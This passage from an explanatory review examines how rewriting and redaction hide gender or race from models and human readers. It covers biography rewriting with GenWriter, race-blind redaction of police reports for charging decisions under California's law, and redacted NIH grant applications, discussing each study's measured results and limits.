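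GRASP's 25.0% is well below the 50% expected from random guesses between two genders. GLM-5 may often have declined to answer, which would be a good result. If it was naming the wrong gender instead, anyone who knew this could reverse its answers, as with the swapped pronouns in the medical exam cases. GRASP also lost more than half the meaning score, so the text may be of little use to its writer.

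These experiments are fixed-model tests, though the model is powerful. A classifier trained on many rewritten texts labelled with the writers' genders could learn editing patterns that a fixed model would miss, such as the use of *Fachkraft* in the German résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied. Duan and colleagues also warn that they can't guarantee protection against stronger future models or readers who have other information about the writer.

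### Rewriting to make decisions more equal

A rewrite can also make decisions more equal without hiding gender. *GenWriter* (Soundararajan and Delany, 2025) rewrites biographies of nurses and surgeons from the collection that De-Arteaga and colleagues assembled. For each sentence about a woman, it looks for a similar sentence about a man in the same part, such as education or work, of another biography. It keeps the structure of the man's sentence, and GPT-4o fills in the woman's details. It does the reverse for men. It leaves names and pronouns in place.

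The researchers trained an occupation classifier on 300 biographies rewritten in this way and tested it on 9,764 others. Their measure of gender bias fell by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons, with no loss of accuracy. When GPT-4o rewrote the biographies without the borrowed sentences, bias fell by only 44% and 12%, and accuracy declined somewhat.

The training set was small, and the result might differ with the full collection. The borrowed sentences also sometimes add information. In one example, the original sentence mentioned only a nurse's master's degree from the University of South Alabama. The new version began with her undergraduate studies, with a blank in place of the university's name. That may be acceptable in training data, but a recruiter would need the original.

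## Police reports and grant applications: redaction for human readers

Redaction can also prepare a text for a person who has to make a decision about its subject. After an arrest in the United States, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect or dismiss the case, often based largely on a written police report. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes both a program that hides race in these reports and its pilot in a large district attorney's office.

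The program follows rules instead of ranking words by attribution, so it is a form of scrubbing. It replaces five kinds of information with placeholders:

- explicit mentions of race
- some physical details, including hair and eye colour
- names and nicknames
- street addresses and neighbourhoods
- officers' names, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer works

The program's rules depend on context, so it hides "Black" in "Black male" but leaves "black jacket" alone. Each person keeps the same label throughout, such as "Victim 1", so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. The program doesn't hide people's sex, which can affect whether a fight looks one-sided.

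In the pilot, the same prosecutor reviewed each case twice. The prosecutor first read the redacted report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the prosecutor read the full report, looked at any photos or video, and made the final decision. If the two decisions differed, the prosecutor had to explain why.

### Testing whether readers can still tell

The researchers tested how well a reader could still infer race, using about 400 cases from the pilot, 43% of which involved a Black suspect. The human reader was a team member with experience of unredacted reports from the same office. After learning which of 15 redacted reports involved a Black suspect, this person estimated the probability that each of the others did. In a second task, the person saw two reports, exactly one of which involved a Black suspect, and had to pick that one. The share of correct choices is by definition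 an AUROC.

The researchers also trained new models with different amounts of information.

| Reader | Information | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Alleged crime only | 0.63 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Person, one report at a time | Redacted report | 0.65 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Person, pairs of reports | Redacted report | 0.70 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Model | Redacted report | 0.75 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Model | Full report | 0.92 | 0.90–0.93 |

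A prosecutor can't make a sensible decision without knowing the alleged crime, so any usable report reveals at least as much about race as the crime does. The practical minimum is therefore 0.63, not 0.5. The human reader did not score significantly above this minimum, and the researchers conclude that their redaction is close to the practical limit. The biographies have a similar minimum for gender, because they have to reveal the person's occupation.

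The model trained on redacted reports gives less support to that conclusion, because it clearly beat the crime-only model. Redaction removed only about 59% of the difference between the full report and the crime alone. Some of the remainder may not come from the wording, since this model also received the suspect's age and sex and flags such as gang involvement. For White suspects, AUROC was 0.55 with the crime alone and 0.69 with the redacted report. *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction*, a web page by the developers at the Computational Policy Lab, describes the result as "close to the theoretical limit" without mentioning that the person's and the model's results differed.

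Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest looking for the subtle cues the model used and considering whether to redact them too. Doing so would be one round of the attribute version of the deletion loop.

#### Why the type of crime is a proxy

The crime-only model does better than guessing because the racial mix of suspects differs from one crime to another. A decision that depends only on the crime can therefore still affect racial groups unequally. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note, for example, that minorities make up a larger share of people who report using crack cocaine than of those who report using powder cocaine. If an office charges crack cases more readily, minorities are affected more, even if no prosecutor learns a suspect's race. A report that matches the crime-only baseline reveals no more about race than the crime itself does, but that may still be enough to produce unequal outcomes.

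### Charging decisions in the pilot

Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases with a redacted review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for the crime, the suspect's record, the prosecutor and other differences, the researchers estimated that redaction multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The interval is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one in either direction. The researchers selected cases at random, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the redacted review, so the comparison was not a proper randomised trial.

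| Suspect | Charged, no redacted review | Charged, redacted review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 56% | 52% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 68% |
| White | 49% | 55% |

The effect of redaction did not differ significantly between racial groups in the adjusted analysis, although the rise for Hispanic suspects looks large. The pilot also had little bias to correct. In the office's decisions from the previous six years, the researchers found no significant difference in charging rates between White suspects and Black or Hispanic suspects after adjusting for the facts of the case. So the pilot shows that an office can work with redacted reports, but not whether redaction would help where prosecutors treat suspects differently by race.

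The second review changed the outcome in 144 of 416 cases, or 35%. After reading the redacted report, prosecutors leaned towards charging in 68% of cases, but their final decision was to charge in only 57%. Perhaps they were harsher on a suspect without a name, or expected the full file to contain more evidence. They may also have chosen "charge" when unsure, to avoid having to justify a later switch from dismissal to a charge. Prosecutors can know the suspect's race when they make the final decision, so redaction can influence that decision only if they are reluctant to depart from their first answer.

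### California's law and a second audit

Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to follow a similar procedure. Under Penal Code section 741 (reproduced by Counsel Stack), an office must first remove "direct means of identifying the race" of suspects, victims and witnesses. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts then decides whether to charge the case. The office then reviews the case again with the unredacted reports and all the evidence, and must record and explain any change in the decision. Offices may exclude some cases, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence and gang crimes.

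Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, asked all 58 counties what they were doing in early 2025. Twenty-nine used the team's newer program, bc2, 17 used something else, 5 said they were not complying, and 7 didn't reply. San Francisco, the site of the original pilot, was one of the five not complying. Poggio (2025) reported in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* that its district attorney said she needed another $1.4 million for software and staff.

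The newer program uses the language model GPT-4.1 to find and replace race-related information. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Walia and colleagues tested it on 1,067 reports from across the country and found that, after redaction, 3.3% still contained a name, an explicit mention of race or a telling physical description.

They then examined whether the redaction required by law removes enough information about race. For each of 1,445 reports, another language model, Grok 4.3, scored how strongly many possible cues, such as names, clothing, religion and neighbourhood, each suggested that the arrested person was not White. The researchers trained logistic regressions on these scores, leaving out the cues that each kind of redaction would remove. They calculated AUROC within each county because a prosecutor already knows which county a case comes from.

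| Information left in the report | AUROC within counties |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.821 |
| What California's rules leave | 0.702 |
| What bc2 leaves | 0.627 |
| Baseline, including the alleged crime | 0.529 |

California's rules cover names, explicit mentions of race and skin colour. The program also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour, which eliminates a further 43% of what the rules leave above the baseline:

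(0.702 − 0.627) / (0.702 − 0.529) ≈ 0.43

About a third of the original advantage over the baseline remains. Walia and colleagues recommend extending the state's redaction rules to cover locations and more physical details. But they would keep some possible clues to race, such as a victim's words in African American English, because the prosecutor needs to know exactly what the victim said.

The baseline here is much lower than the 0.63 in the pilot. One likely reason is that the researchers initially asked police departments for assault reports, so the crimes in this collection probably vary less. The attainable limit therefore depends on the mix of cases and must be measured separately for each collection.

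These figures estimate what a perfect redaction would leave, since Grok scored the original reports and nobody trained a model on redacted ones. A name in the original may have influenced Grok's score for clothing, which would make redaction look less effective than it is. Any cue Grok missed would make it look more effective. The researchers also trained a model on embeddings of the unredacted reports, and it reached only 0.673 even with names and explicit mentions of race included. They attribute this to the small sample. A low score from the same test on redacted reports would therefore, on its own, have been weak evidence that the redaction worked.

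#### The randomised trial and New York's bill

Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a larger trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, that should give better evidence about decisions. They planned to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to either the usual procedure or the two-stage review. The main question is whether the two-stage review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They calculated an 81% chance of detecting the effect if the existing gap was 2.75 percentage points and redaction removed 90% of it, and the chance would be lower if the gap was smaller.

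Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they gave no results, and none appear to have been published since. Poggio reports that an analysis in Yolo County, which adopted the original program in 2021, found no statistically significant difference in charging by race.

New York legislators introduced a bill modelled on California's law in early 2026, and it would take effect in January 2027, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A10072* (2026). FastDemocracy's *S 9475* (2026) lists no vote by either full chamber and no action after April 20, when one Senate committee sent the bill to another.

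Some critics think blinding could make outcomes less equal. In *Justice without Sight*, Tambornino describes Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 North Carolina cases. It found that prosecutors who blamed racial disparities on bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for similar White defendants. Shaffer worries that hiding race would stop such prosecutors from compensating for bias elsewhere in the system. Public defenders also told Poggio that biased policing has already affected which cases reach the prosecutor.

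### Redacting grant applications

In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (2021), Nakamura, Mann and colleagues tested redaction on real applications for medical research funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 from White scientists matched to them on earlier scores, career stage and other characteristics, and 400 from White scientists chosen at random. Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details, which took two to eight hours per application, plus two to four hours of checking. Three reviewers then scored the original version of each application, and three others scored the redacted version.

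After scoring, the reviewers guessed each applicant's race. Redaction reduced the share of correct guesses from 58% to 28% for Black applicants, but only from 93% to 87% for White applicants. Only about 2% of applicants for NIH research grants are Black, so a reviewer with no other information would naturally guess "White". The high share of correct guesses for White applicants therefore doesn't show that they were easy to identify. After redaction, reviewers also guessed "White" for 61% of the Black applicants.

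Reviewers who guessed an applicant's race from a redacted application were right 70% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had always guessed "White" (67%). But when they guessed "Black", they were right in 336 of 384 cases (88%), so some redacted applications must have contained strong clues to race, even though most did not. In about 22% of the redacted reviews, the reviewer correctly named the applicant or the research group.

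#### How the gap in scores narrowed

The scale runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction roughly halved the gap in both comparisons, but only because White applicants received worse scores. Black applicants' scores hardly changed, even though reviewers were much less likely to realise that they were Black. If reviewers had been marking people down for being Black, those scores would probably have improved. This suggests instead that White applicants had some advantage that they lost when redaction removed their names and institutions.

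Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers may normally give extra credit to well-known scientists and institutions, which would favour White applicants on average. In that case, redaction made the reviews fairer. Alternatively, redaction may have made the applications harder to judge. A leading expert in a technique might rely on their name to show that they can use it, and leave out details that a less well-known applicant would include. Applicants who expected blind review would add those details, and the effect of redaction would probably disappear.

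The evidence for the narrowing is also mixed. In the main analysis, which was planned in advance and used the matched applications, the difference between the effects on Black and White applicants was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). It was significant in a secondary analysis with the randomly chosen applications. Reviewers also knew the study was about anonymisation, so some may have tried to avoid seeming prejudiced.

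### Hiding race from a person and from a model

The model probably scored higher than the human reader on redacted police reports because it could combine many weak cues. The physicians who read redacted clinical notes also did little better than guessing, although models could still predict race from such notes. Passing a test with human readers is therefore weak evidence that a text is safe as training data.

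People can also know things that are not in the text. In 2025, prosecutors in Contra Costa County recorded 1,295 cases that they couldn't review blind because they already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, and 678 in which the redaction had missed something. Better redaction wouldn't solve the first problem, but giving the case to another prosecutor might.

Human readers may also get better at guessing race with practice. The person who tested the police reports had seen only 15 answers, while a prosecutor using the two-stage procedure can learn the suspect's race soon after every preliminary decision. After a few hundred cases, the prosecutor may have learned some of the cues the model used. Testing prosecutors again after a year would show whether they had improved.

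A prosecutor's prejudice against Black suspects can affect a case only if the prosecutor believes the suspect is Black, so redaction that leaves the prosecutor unsure may be enough to keep that prejudice out of the decision. But Walia and colleagues point out that in a county where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group, a blinded prosecutor may assume that every suspect does and treat them all more harshly.

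A model trained on biased charging decisions could reproduce the bias through proxies alone, as the treatment model did with the clinical notes. To prevent this by redaction, a developer would have to remove far more than the proxies a human reader would notice, while leaving enough of the report to show what the suspect is accused of doing.
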